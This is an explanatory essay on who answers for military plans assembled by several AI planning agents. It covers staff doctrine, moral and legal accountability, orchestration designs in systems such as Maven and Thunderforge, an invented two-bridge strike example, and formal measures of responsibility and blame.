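# Accountability for military plans made by several AI planners

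## Who answers for a military plan

A military plan sets out what an armed force will do, with which units, when and why. If an attack in the plan kills people whom the law protects, courts, governments, the force itself and the families of the dead may all ask who answers for it. The responsible person is easy to identify when one officer chose the target and gave the order, but most plans have many authors, and software now does part of the work. Armed forces are beginning to use AI planners, software agents that each produce part of a plan, such as a target list, a route or a strike schedule, and to combine the results into options for a commander. A harmful plan can then result from a combination that no single officer or program wrote.

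### How a staff makes a plan

Commanders rarely write plans alone. Their staffs have sections for areas such as intelligence, operations, supply, and "fires" (artillery and air strikes). The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) divides the staff's work into seven steps, from receiving a mission to issuing an order. *Joint Planning*, the doctrine for operations that involve several U.S. services, has nearly the same seven steps.

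Early on, the commander states an intent, a short account of what the operation must achieve, and gives guidance on priorities. The staff drafts several courses of action, each a complete option for carrying out the mission, plays them through against what the enemy might do, and then compares them. One technique scores each option from 1 to 10 on every criterion and adds up the scores. It is quick, but the U.S. Army warns that when the criteria are fuel and casualties, adding the scores can make one gallon count the same as one casualty.

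The staff recommends an option to the commander. If its members cannot agree, the chief of staff or the executive officer decides which one to recommend, and the staff should tell the commander about any serious disagreement. The commander can accept the recommendation, change it, or reject every option and have the staff start again. When choosing an option, the commander also states how much risk they will accept.

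The operations officer typically appoints one planner to compile all the sections' contributions into one order. A senior officer checks the whole order for gaps and contradictions, either by reading it or by having each section brief its part aloud. The staff also checks the order against those of higher and neighbouring headquarters. The commander then normally signs the base order but not its attachments, which usually specify who fires at what. The U.S. Army tells commanders to review the attachments before signing.

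*Joint Planning* states that "Commanders own the planning process". The staff offers solutions and the commander decides. Even without AI, dozens of people write a plan, and the one person who approves it has written very little of it. But in the human process, there is at least a known person at the point where the parts of the plan are combined.

### Four senses of accountability

"Accountability" covers several different things here, and a good deal of argument about military AI slides from one to another.

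The military duty of command is the broadest. By long tradition, a commander answers for everything the unit does or fails to do, including what subordinates do without the commander's knowledge. The consequences are professional, such as a reprimand or loss of command, and superiors can impose them without proving a crime.

Moral responsibility has stricter conditions. According to Andreas Matthias in *The responsibility gap* (2004), judging people responsible means thinking that they should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs when asked, or that reactions like resentment and praise toward them are appropriate. Either way, they must have had control, which means they knew the particular facts and were free to choose among real alternatives.

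To hold someone criminally liable, a prosecutor has to show that a particular person committed or contributed to a defined crime with the state of mind, or mens rea, that the crime requires. Command responsibility, the liability of superiors who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, is also a criminal doctrine and is much narrower than the general duty of command.

Finally, a state is liable under international law for what its armed forces do. This liability does not fall on any individual, and the state owes reparation for breaches whether or not any soldier goes to prison.

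The law of armed conflict determines whether a civilian death is a breach, and three of its rules matter most for planning. Distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. In a large plan, one section may have estimated that harm and another the advantage.

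Who is responsible for an event can depend on which of the four senses is meant. Chris Jenks, a law professor writing in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, points out that the law of armed conflict offers no remedy, individual or collective, for civilians killed in a lawful attack. The commander still answers to superiors for such an attack, and perhaps to conscience, but a criminal court has nothing to try. The US Department of Defense adopted AI principles in 2020, and the one on responsibility requires that human beings "remain responsible for the development, deployment, use, and outcomes" of its AI systems, without specifying the sense. Jenks thinks the principle obscures a real question, because humans can be responsible for decisions to use a system without some human being responsible for every mishap that follows.

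### Software that advises and weapons that choose

A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person formally takes. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), gives the example of LOCAAS, a flying munition that the US Air Force was then developing to search 33 square miles, identify targets such as air-defence missiles and attack them. International debate about such weapons has produced the demand for "meaningful human control", which means that people must substantively control the use of force. Planning software is a decision-support system, since a commander reads its output and signs the plan.

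That signature may not fully settle who is responsible. Sparrow accepts that human approval of every lethal decision avoids his worries in the short to medium term. But he describes a fighter pilot whose display shows icons for friend and foe, with a threat level and likely path for each object, all worked out by an AI system from radar and other sensors. The pilot decides to fire, but if the icon was wrong, the question of who is responsible for the information behind that decision arises again.

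AI agents make it harder to separate supporting a decision from making one. An AI agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts towards a goal without a person directing each step, whereas conventional software follows fixed rules. Several agents that cooperate or compete form a multi-agent system, which can break a large problem into smaller ones and work on them in parallel. In *Beyond Linear Planning* (2025), Liikola and Blomvall, two serving officers, argue for using such systems in military planning. They say that human planners oversimplify when they have too much information, and that agents could offer options that an institution set in its habits would never generate. They expect agents to become "active participants in operational design" and reject the description of AI as just a decision-support system, though they also hold that the human role remains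 decisive. If agents do become active participants, "decision support" will still describe the software's formal position but will be a poor guide to its influence.

Speed also makes accountability harder. Jenks cites Project Convergence, a 2020 US military exercise that combined four AI algorithms with new networks and command tools. It cut the time from detecting a threat to launching a response from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, which is too short for a staff briefing.

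### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that because many officials contribute in many ways to the decisions of a modern state, it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility for the result to any one of them. He called this the problem of many hands. In a later version of the text, *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004), he describes the difficulty as one that exists "even in principle", so better record-keeping would not remove it. He also criticizes moral philosophers for picturing the official as someone who gathers the information and carries out the decision alone.

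Thompson rejects the two usual ways of assigning responsibility. The hierarchical one places it on whoever is at the top, much as the military duty of command does. The collective one places it on the organisation or on everybody in it. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) objects that blaming the organisation alone makes its members all equally blameworthy or all excused, whatever each of them did.

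Thompson instead tests individuals one at a time. He holds people morally responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions were a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other act sufficient to produce it. This rules out the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", which is often true in a large organisation but would clear every replacement too, leaving no one responsible. Ignorance excuses only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Not foreseeing the specific blunder does not excuse senior officials if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. People who say "I had no choice" usually had choices but disliked them.

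Under these tests, more people are to blame than one might expect. But Thompson concedes that even after an investigator has given everyone their due share of blame, the harm may exceed the sum of the individual faults. Investigators also have reasons to stop short of blaming individuals. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 interviewed hundreds of people and published 567 pages, but it declined to assign individual blame. One of its co-chairs later explained that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission.

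### The responsibility gap

Matthias starts from ordinary machines, where the division of responsibility works well. The manufacturer specifies in the operating manual what a machine will do, and in doing so transfers control to the operator. A candle's owner is responsible if it burns down the house, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes, because no one expects a candle to explode in normal use.

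Machines that learn while they work upset this arrangement. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The operator gave no command that caused the delay. The manufacturer built a sound algorithm, which then changed its own parameters in response to the building's traffic. Such a system improves by trial and error, so some errors are part of the design and not a sign of negligence. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to assume responsibility for them, and he calls these cases the responsibility gap. Supervision does not always close the gap, because a human cannot usefully supervise a machine that has better information than the supervisor, or one that works too fast and with too many variables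 to follow.

The argument from learning is weaker for an AI planner whose parameters stay fixed during an operation, since its makers can at least test the system the staff will use. The point about information and speed still applies fully.

Sparrow applies the argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms, with full knowledge of the situation and for reasons of its own. This would be a war crime if a human did it, so Sparrow asks whether the programmers, the commander or the machine could be held responsible. The programmers may have disclosed that the system could attack the wrong targets, and an autonomous system can by definition act in ways they did not predict. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Officers are held responsible for artillery shells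 that land off target, but a shell does not choose where to land, and the more the machine chooses for itself, the less fair it is to punish the commander. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow holds that just war requires that someone can be justly responsible for each death, and he concludes that deploying such weapons would be unethical.

Schulzke rejects the claim that no one can be held responsible, arguing in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can settle the matter because responsibility in a hierarchy never rested on one isolated person. Jenks asks why AI should face a stricter test than people do. Suppose a commander sends out two systems, one with a crew and one run by AI, and each attacks a school after mistaking it for an enemy command post. If no one could reasonably have foreseen the error, no one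 is criminally liable for the first such mishap in either case. Sparrow had partly anticipated this argument. He grants that accidents without a culprit happen in war as regrettable exceptions, but he objects to a means of fighting whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to find anyone responsible. Much then depends on how often the machine's errors are foreseeable, which varies with the system and how well its users know it.

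### Too many people, or none

The two problems are easy to confuse because both end with a harm and no obvious culprit. The school example shows how they differ. Suppose a human staff put the school on the target list. An intelligence officer relied on an old report, a planner in the fires section did not ask for a newer one, the officer compiling the order missed a contradiction between two annexes, and the commander skimmed the attachments. Each of them could have acted otherwise, but there were too many contributors, each responsible for too small a share of the harm, for any one to be the obvious culprit. A patient investigator can still make progress by describing more exactly what each person did.

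Now suppose that a single autonomous system misidentified the school in a way that its makers and its commander could neither predict nor prevent. A more exact description of what happened does not help here, because the cause is already easy to identify. It is a machine, which does not qualify as responsible, and the makers and commander lacked the knowledge or control they would need to qualify.

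The standard reply to each problem relies on a condition that the other problem removes. Thompson's method requires a person behind every contribution who can be questioned about causes and excuses. The appeal to the chain of command requires an identifiable officer for every machine, whose use of it can be judged. A plan made by several AI planners may meet neither requirement. Software produces the parts and may also combine them, while many people choose the data, connect the systems, set the limits, check fragments of the output and approve the whole. Who answers for such a plan, and in which of the four senses, when too many people were involved and none of them made the contribution that caused the damage?

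## How several AI planners produce one plan

A human staff splits a plan among its sections, and one named officer compiles the parts. When AI planners draft the parts, software can take over the splitting, the compiling or both. Engineers can connect the planners in several ways, and their choice affects how much of the plan anyone can inspect before the commander signs it.

### Ways to connect the planners

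The easiest design to picture has a central orchestrator. The staff enters the mission, the commander's intent and limits such as a list of places that no one may strike. The orchestrator breaks this request into tasks and sends each to a specialist planner. One specialist estimates how many civilians will be near a site, another looks for routes, and another matches weapons to targets. Each receives only the data and instructions for its own task. The orchestrator then merges the results into a few courses of action. A staff officer could inspect the list of tasks, the specialists' results or the finished courses of action. But the design is meant to spare the staff from reading everything, so most of their attention will probably go to the finished courses of action.

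Scale AI leads the Pentagon's Thunderforge planning project. Dan Tadross, its head of public sector work, told IEEE Spectrum that its agents collaborate by "fusing separate analyses into a more comprehensive view", in an article excerpted as beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*. Each agent acts as a digital staff officer. The US Army's cyber command has extended the comparison with human posts to a whole team. According to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), one of its task forces has "mapped out" a network defense team in which agents fill roles such as network analyst.

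In a chain of hand-offs, each planner's output is the next planner's input, and there is no central coordinator. Aegis-4, a research project at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the planning of network defence among four agents in this way. The first describes the environment, the second works out what the defenders need to know, the third translates those needs into enemy behaviour to look for and the data that would reveal it, and the fourth checks that the sensors are in the right places. Nesburg, who runs the project, is still evaluating whether such workflows are reliable. The hand-offs are obvious places for people to check the work, but someone reading the fourth output may have no idea what the first planner assumed.

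Planners can also work from a shared picture, a live map or database that all of them read and write. It contains sensor reports, unit positions and the planners' own entries, and each planner responds when something relevant changes. The best-known example is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, though people use it as well as software. In *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, Matt Mande and Gregory Allen quote unpublished documents from Palantir, which makes the system. The documents describe interfaces that "share a live, synchronized view of the Battlespace". Anyone with access can look at a shared picture at any time, but they see its present state, and a newer entry may already have replaced the one a planner used twenty minutes earlier. A planner may also never submit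 finished work for someone to check.

Finally, the planners can divide the work among themselves. In an auction, a program announces a task, such as hitting a radar site before 06:00, and each planner that controls a suitable unit submits a bid. If an artillery battery needs 10 minutes, an aircraft needs 25, and the bidding formula counts only time, the battery wins. The aircraft might carry a smaller warhead that would endanger fewer people in the next street, but this affects the result only if someone included it in the formula. The auction produces a list of who does what. A person can read the bids and awards, but the most important human decision came earlier, when someone wrote the formula. In a negotiation, the planners instead exchange offers and counter-offers until they reach an allocation that satisfies all of their rules. The record is then a long series of exchanges with no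 single award to examine.

No public evidence shows that US forces plan attacks by auction. The closest thing is a research programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on groups of agents that coordinate without a central controller. Its call for proposals, *HR001126S0010 Amendment 01*, describes centralized orchestration as "brittle" and asks for agents that can carry out long missions "while remaining under control". A central orchestrator is a single point of failure, but removing it also removes the one place where an inspector could expect to find the whole plan being put together.

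### Where authorship disappears

Any of these designs can produce a decision that nobody made. This can happen as early as when the task is split, because a question may not be assigned to any planner. If one planner handles roads and another handles targets, neither may be assigned to check how a road closure affects the number of people near a target. The officer who typed in the mission may never see the list of tasks and so cannot notice what is missing.

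Some of the splitting also happens before the software starts. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system built courses of action in less than a minute. Evaluators rated 97 percent of its solutions viable, against 48 percent for human planners, who took about 19 minutes. Viable meant roughly that the plan could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. But the trial lasted only two weeks, and the vendor had cleaned up the data and translated the narrative material before the software received the problem. One operator called the output an "80 percent solution", which experienced planners still had to finish. The preparation matters for accountability as much as the speed does, because whoever translates the narrative material decides what the software will treat as part of the problem. For example,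 a line in an intelligence report about families leaving a town has no effect on the plan if the translator leaves it out.

Software can also leave a decision without a human author by discarding options before anyone sees them. Suppose a planner can choose among 5 targets, 4 weapons and 6 start times, which makes 120 combinations, and the commander has time to read three. The software has rejected the other 117, perhaps for good reasons, but no person decided against any of them. Maven already ranks alternatives at a smaller scale. According to CSIS, it has an algorithm that proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets available for a strike, and in public demonstrations the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Human planners drop weak options early too, but a colleague can ask them why. A commander who dislikes all three options can ask for more, but the software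 will choose the next three by the same ranking rule unless somebody changes it.

Merging the planners' outputs loses information in a different way. An orchestrator can fairly easily check whether two units need the same road or aircraft, but it is harder to check whether one part of the plan changes an assumption behind another, since the assumption may not appear in the output. If a language model does the merging, it also writes new sentences that neither planner produced, and these can present a measured figure from one planner and a rough guess from another in the same confident tone.

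AI planners can also revise a plan repeatedly. In 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced that Thunderforge's agents would simulate planning scenarios and "refine proposed courses of action" (The Washington Times, 2025). After forty rounds of revision, the start time of an attack may have moved six times for six different reasons, and the final version shows only the last change. Liikola and Blomvall want revision to continue during the fighting. In their account, objectives become fluid instead of fixed endpoints, and agents with sufficient authorization help to adjust tactics in real time. This might well produce better plans, but a commander signs a particular version, and units could carry out a later one.

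AI agents may write some of a plan's details after the commander has approved it. An essay from Harvard's Belfer Center proposes that once a commander has chosen a course of action, agents could quickly issue the resulting orders, saving hundreds of staff hours in each planning cycle. Human staffs also fill in details after a decision, but an officer writes each attachment and can answer questions about it.

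### What US forces are using

The US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, launched Agent Network on 25 June 2026. In its AI strategy that January, the department had set the project's scope as battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (Department of War, 2026). The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. The regional commands for the Pacific, for Europe, and for Central and South America are partners in the project. The two companies the department names are Palantir and Lumbra, a start-up led by military and intelligence veterans.

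According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department adds that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Perez, a reporter for MeriTalk, writes that the agents will recommend courses of action and that the first uses include "predictive targeting". Officials told her they wanted a common network of agents so that units would not each have to build their own tools.

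Much less is public about how the network produces an option. The department credits Lumbra with orchestration technology that already runs on government systems. Lumbra's *Nebula*, a sales listing for the company's orchestration platform, advertises that customers can connect any model, agent or data source and that the platform keeps "full audit trails" and provenance records. A company profile on the jobs site Simplify, summarizing SiliconANGLE's reporting, adds that Lumbra's software traces each agent's claims back to their source data. These features would help a later investigator if they work as advertised and Agent Network uses them, but they are a vendor's claims, and the department has not confirmed which of them are in the network. The department's launch announcement leaves out how many agents there are, which program divides the tasks, how the system ranks and drops options,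 and whether anything recalculates civilian harm after a merge.

The promise about selecting targets is also narrow. Its most natural reading is that a human makes the final choice of what to attack, which still allows software to choose which possible targets reach the commander's screen and in what order. The US Army is more explicit about its own trial in Colorado. Heininger (2025), in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, writes that a division trained AI models to "nominate targets" from sensor data, after which the commander decided whether to order a fire mission. A commander can look directly at a nomination from one model, but an option assembled by many agents contains earlier choices that the commander may not know about, even after formally selecting the target.

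Agent Network builds on the Palantir technology that underpins the Maven Smart System, and Maven is better documented. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017 to bring AI to military users. At first its models mainly found objects in drone and satellite pictures. By 2026, according to DefenseScoop (2026), the system could also put live data on shared maps, track targets and recommend weapons. In a demonstration, computer vision marks a possible target with a yellow box. The user selects it, compares the aircraft or other assets that could strike it, orders the strike and watches the result, all in one program. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the department's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. Staff had to move information between those older systems by hand, which was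 slow and tedious but meant that a person handled the information at each transfer.

Other parts of Maven make it more like a planning staff made of software. According to CSIS, Palantir's unpublished documents list "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution" among Maven's basic capabilities. They also describe a tool that provides interactive assistants and another that lets users build and release language-model functions without writing code. Palantir has separately shown how detections from another company's AI can enter Maven, where an agent uses them to recommend next steps. So Palantir, an outside vendor and a sergeant who built a function may each have made one of the planners behind a single recommendation. Palantir is Maven's integrator, the organisation that makes these pieces work together.

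The language model that the agents run on can also change. Anthropic's Claude had powered these tools up to the time Mande and Allen wrote, but President Trump had by then ordered federal agencies to stop using it within six months. Palantir says its software works with many models. An agent may keep its name and task while running on a different model from the one the staff learned to trust.

Maven is widely used. A senior Pentagon official told a conference that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). NATO has also bought a version (Rozouvan, *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*). But user numbers are little guide to how many staffs rely on it for whole plans. Sources in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) complained that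 the department had disclosed little evidence of progress beyond "fragmented deployments". It has also become harder to find out who runs the programme. In autumn 2026, the office in charge of both Maven and Agent Network changed its name to the Super Intelligence Office and removed most of its officials from its website. Pentagon spokespersons then declined to confirm who directs Maven (Vincent, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026).

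Thunderforge is a separate project, and its developers have been more open about its design. The Defense Innovation Unit announced it in March 2025, with Scale AI supplying the agents, Microsoft the language models and Anduril the modelling software. It started with the commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. DefenseScoop (2025) listed its first intended uses as campaign development, theatre-wide resource allocation and strategic assessment, which involve larger and slower decisions than a single strike. The Indo-Pacific command planned to use the project's work in an annual tabletop exercise, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025), and the command tested some of the AI capabilities in June 2025.

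At that stage, several agents critiqued war plans in parallel and flagged weaknesses that human planners had missed. Humans still write a plan that agents only critique, but they don't write the options that agents generate. Tadross expects planners to move from being "in the loop", managing each step of a process, to being "on the loop", judging the options that agents generate. Bryce Goodman, who leads the project for the Pentagon, warned that a language model may offer a convincing plan that turns out to send a warship through Australia. Anyone with a map could catch that mistake. An article in Military Strategy Magazine went further than Goodman and doubted whether staffs made only of language models were yet fit to plan above the tactical level.

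*Media Monitor* (2026), citing Breaking Defense, reports that Thunderforge was in use across both commands by October 2026, and that planning teams in an independent test had completed mission analysis 36 percent faster, with quality at least equal to control groups'. The item promotes an eBook by Scale AI and does not name the organisation that ran the test. Mission analysis is an early stage of planning, before the staff drafts any courses of action. Scale AI's sponsored page, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, makes the considerably larger claim that planning time as a whole fell by 36 percent.

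All these projects have named programme offices, but smaller agents may not. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, an intelligence security official from outside the Agent Network programme said that many defence offices were starting to deploy agents and that staff could build their own. The official was enthusiastic, but thought that tracking every agent's performance was a major challenge and that governing them all would be nearly impossible.

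### The two-bridge plan

An invented example shows how a merge can go wrong even when every planner does its own task properly. A town has a north bridge and a south bridge. Enemy vehicles will cross the south bridge at 06:00, and the commander wants to strike them there. Civilians are leaving the town by the north bridge. Assume that a strike on either bridge would kill everyone on it, that two civilian deaths would be proportionate to the military advantage, and that sixty would be excessive.

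At 04:00, an AI planner that estimates civilian presence predicts that 2 civilians will be on the south bridge at 06:00. This is a good estimate if both bridges are open. A route planner then closes the north bridge to all other traffic from 05:00 so that a friendly supply column can cross the river. The closure diverts evacuating civilians to the south bridge, which would raise the estimate for 06:00 from 2 to 60. A fires planner uses the 04:00 estimate to schedule a strike on the south bridge for 06:00. The orchestrator merges the parts into one plan without requesting a new estimate and ranks that plan first among its options. The commander reads that the strike will destroy the enemy vehicles, that the supply column will arrive on time and that 2 civilians are at risk, and approves the plan.

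| Part | Result | Check that it passed | What the check did not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 2 civilians on the south bridge at 06:00 | The figure fits the traffic at 04:00 | Later changes to the roads |
| Route plan | North bridge closed from 05:00 | The column arrives on time, and civilians still have an open bridge | A strike on the open bridge |
| Fires plan | Strike on the south bridge at 06:00 | A weapon is available, and the estimated harm is within the limit | Whether the estimate is still valid |
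| Merge | One course of action, ranked first | No two units need the same road or weapon at once | The effect of one part on another's figures |

Closing the north bridge without a strike kills nobody, and a strike without the closure kills 2 people. Together they kill 60, so separate estimates for the two actions miss 58 of the deaths. Stricter checks on each action would not have helped much. A better estimator at 04:00 would still have predicted about 2 deaths, because its data did not yet include the closure.

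Someone has to check the parts against each other, and that work grows quickly with the size of the plan. A plan with 4 parts has 6 pairs that might interact, while a plan with 40 parts has 780, not counting effects that involve three or more parts. Most of those pairs are harmless and an experienced officer would skip them, but it is hard to know which ones to skip. An officer who knew about both the evacuation and the closure might have spotted the problem immediately, but the software divided the task so that nobody needed to know about both.

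The same three planners could have avoided the attack if their engineers had connected them differently. If the estimator had run after the route planner in a chain, the figure would have been 60 from the start. A shared picture could have triggered a new estimate as soon as the route planner recorded the closure, if someone had programmed the estimator to respond to road closures. Otherwise the map would have shown the north bridge closed and an old figure of 2 beside the south bridge. An auction would have made no difference if the bids for the strike used the 04:00 estimate.

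Tracing each claim to its source would not have exposed the problem by itself either, because the figure of 2 did come from the estimator, which calculated it from real traffic. There was no rule that a road closure cancels any estimate that depends on the road. If anyone could have written that rule months before the operation, it may have been an engineer at the integrator who had never heard of the town.

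## Tracing a harm to a planner, a merge or a person

Suppose that units carry out the two-bridge plan and 60 civilians die. An investigator with access to the whole plan can see that the route planner closed the north bridge, the fires planner set the strike for 06:00, nothing triggered a new estimate for the south bridge, and the commander approved the result. It is harder to work out how much each of these contributed to the deaths and which people are responsible for them. Computer scientists have approached this problem by writing formal definitions of responsibility and by building software that searches the logs of failed AI agents for the fault.

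### How much each factor mattered

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from the common idea that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Oddly, under that test no vote causes an 11–0 election win, because the candidate would have won without any one of them. Chockler and Halpern therefore measure how close each factor was to being decisive. Its degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make it decisive. In a 6–5 win, each winning vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and the score is 1. In an 11–0 win, five other voters must switch before any remaining vote is decisive, so each vote scores 1/6. A factor that is not a cause scores 0.

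The calculation needs a causal model, which is a list of things that could have gone differently and equations for how they affect each other. For the two-bridge plan, let C, T, M and A each equal 1 if, respectively, the north bridge closes, the strike is at 06:00, the re-estimate is missing and the commander approves. Let H equal 1 if the attack kills the 60 civilians. Then:

H = C × T × M × A

Without the closure, the strike would have killed 2 people. A strike before 05:00 would have come too early to hit the diverted civilians. A new estimate of 60 would have exceeded the limit that the fires planner checks, which we can assume would have stopped the attack. Without approval, there would have been no attack. Each factor is decisive as things stand, so each scores 1 and the measure cannot rank them. Similarly, a harm that required forty separate conditions would have forty factors with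 a score of 1.

If a second AI planner had independently ordered the same closure, cancelling either order would leave the bridge closed, so neither would be decisive until someone removed the other. For each order, k would be 1 and the score would fall to 1/2, while the strike time, the missing re-estimate and the approval would keep their scores of 1. If ten planners had ordered the closure, each order would score only 1/10. This is a strange result if the aim is to decide who should answer for the deaths, because the bridge is still closed and each planner did the same thing as before. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that American tort law often holds a wrongdoer no less responsible when another also caused the injury. Thompson's test, which asks whether an act would have been necessary without the other sufficient acts, also counts each order as a full cause.

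Other ways of scoring do not separate the four original factors either. Chockler and Halpern suggest giving some variables more weight, but under their formula a factor that is already decisive scores 1 whatever its weight. They also mention the Shapley value, a method from game theory that adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each contributes when it is added. In the two-bridge plan, the harm occurs only once the last factor is added, and each factor is last in a quarter of the orders, so each scores 1/4. The scores now add up to 1 but are still equal.

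The measure is more useful for prevention. A score of 1 marks a place where a single change would have saved about 58 people, and engineers can compare the drawbacks of the possible changes. Requiring a new estimate after every road closure would probably have much smaller drawbacks than never closing roads.

Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refinement that considers what is normal, since people tend to pick out the unusual event as the cause. If staffs always recalculate civilian harm after closing a road, the missing re-estimate stands out and the commander's signature looks routine. But there may not yet be a normal practice for AI planners. The investigator would then have to decide what the software should have done, which is much of what the parties will be arguing about.

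Only one of the four factors, the approval, was the act of a person. To reach other people, the investigator has to extend the model backwards to include earlier decisions, such as those of the officer who asked for the supply column to cross at that hour and the engineer who left out a rule on stale estimates. These decisions may also have been necessary, in which case they would score 1 too, and causation alone would give the investigator a long list of people with identical scores.

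### What people believed beforehand

Degree of responsibility does not depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. When they all fire, the marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the other nine have 0. Because all ten fired with the same beliefs, Chockler and Halpern give each of them a degree of blame of 1/10.

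Blame here means a person's expected degree of responsibility, given what they believed before acting. It is the average of their degrees of responsibility across the situations they thought possible, weighted by the probability they gave each one.

Suppose the commander thought there was a 2 percent chance that the civilian estimate was stale. For simplicity, assume that whenever the estimate is stale, it makes a disproportionate attack look proportionate and the commander's approval is decisive. The commander's degree of blame is (0.02 × 1) + (0.98 × 0) = 0.02. The integrator, which connected the planners, had found stale estimates in 30 percent of its test merges but released the software anyway. If it expected the same rate in use, its degree of blame is 0.30, fifteen times the commander's.

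This distinguishes the commander from the integrator, which the first measure does not. The commander's approval and the integrator's release of the software were both necessary for the harm, but the integrator had much better reason to expect it. A military investigation that examined only the person who signed the plan would miss this difference.

The measure also ignores the size of the harm, so a 2 percent chance of killing 60 people and a 2 percent chance of denting a lorry both give 0.02. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out a person's intentions and the alternatives they had, though they say that moral judgment needs both. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure of responsibility.

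For a military plan, the biggest omission from this measure may be the duty to find out. A commander who never considered that an estimate might be stale has a degree of blame of 0. An integrator that ran no tests and sincerely put the chance at 1 percent would score 0.01, one thirtieth of the score of the company that tested its product. Chockler and Halpern recognize this problem. In their example, a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 given what the doctor actually believed. But a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure, and the degree of blame is high given the beliefs the doctor would then have had.

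The same formula works with either set of beliefs. If the integrator's test report was available to the staff and a careful commander would have asked for it, the commander's score rises from 0.02 to 0.30. The arithmetic is easy, but people disagree about what a careful commander would have asked. Criminal law has its own tests of what commanders knew or should have known, which don't use probabilities.

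### Blame within a team plan

*Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) comes closer to the case of several planners. In its model, a team plan assigns each task to an agent, which may be a person or a program. A task may have preconditions that other tasks must bring about. An agent performs a task if the preconditions hold and the agent intends to do it. When the plan fails, an agent's degree of responsibility is m/k. In the simplest case, k is the number of unperformed tasks that together caused the failure, and m is the number of those tasks that the agent refused to do.

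In one example, a road upgrade, one contractor must lay cables under the road, and another must prepare the site beforehand and surface the road afterwards. The second contractor does neither job, so the first cannot start. If the cable layer was willing to work, the second contractor has a responsibility of 2/2 and the cable layer has 0. If the cable layer would not have turned up anyway, three tasks lacked a willing agent, so the second contractor has 2/3 and the cable layer has 1/3. An investigator who thinks both cases equally likely gives the cable layer a degree of blame of 1/6. This sensibly protects an agent whose task somebody else made impossible.

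The model also covers tasks that undo another task's preconditions. Cables can't be laid under the road once it is surfaced, so they must be laid first. Closing the north bridge had a similar effect, because it removed a condition that the estimate of 2 civilians depended on.

But the model would not assign anyone responsibility for the 60 deaths. Alechina and colleagues look only for agents that did not do their tasks, and in the two-bridge plan all of them did. The plan also reached its stated goals, since the strike destroyed the vehicles and the supply column arrived on time. Adding a limit on civilian deaths to the goals would not fix this, because the plan would then be unsound from the start, and the model only scores agents that did not carry out a sound plan, not whoever put the plan together.

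### Finding the fault in a log

All of these calculations assume that the investigator already knows how the parts affected each other. In practice, the investigator starts with logs. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could find the fault from such logs. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents trying to answer questions by browsing the web, reading files and using other tools. Three experts named the agent mainly responsible for each failure and the step at which it made its decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. The experts needed 84 hours in all, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their answers.

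The language models did much worse than the experts. They identified the agent most accurately when given the whole log at once, and were right 53.5 percent of the time. They identified the step most accurately when given the log one step at a time, but were right only 14.2 percent of the time. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, they almost never found the right step.

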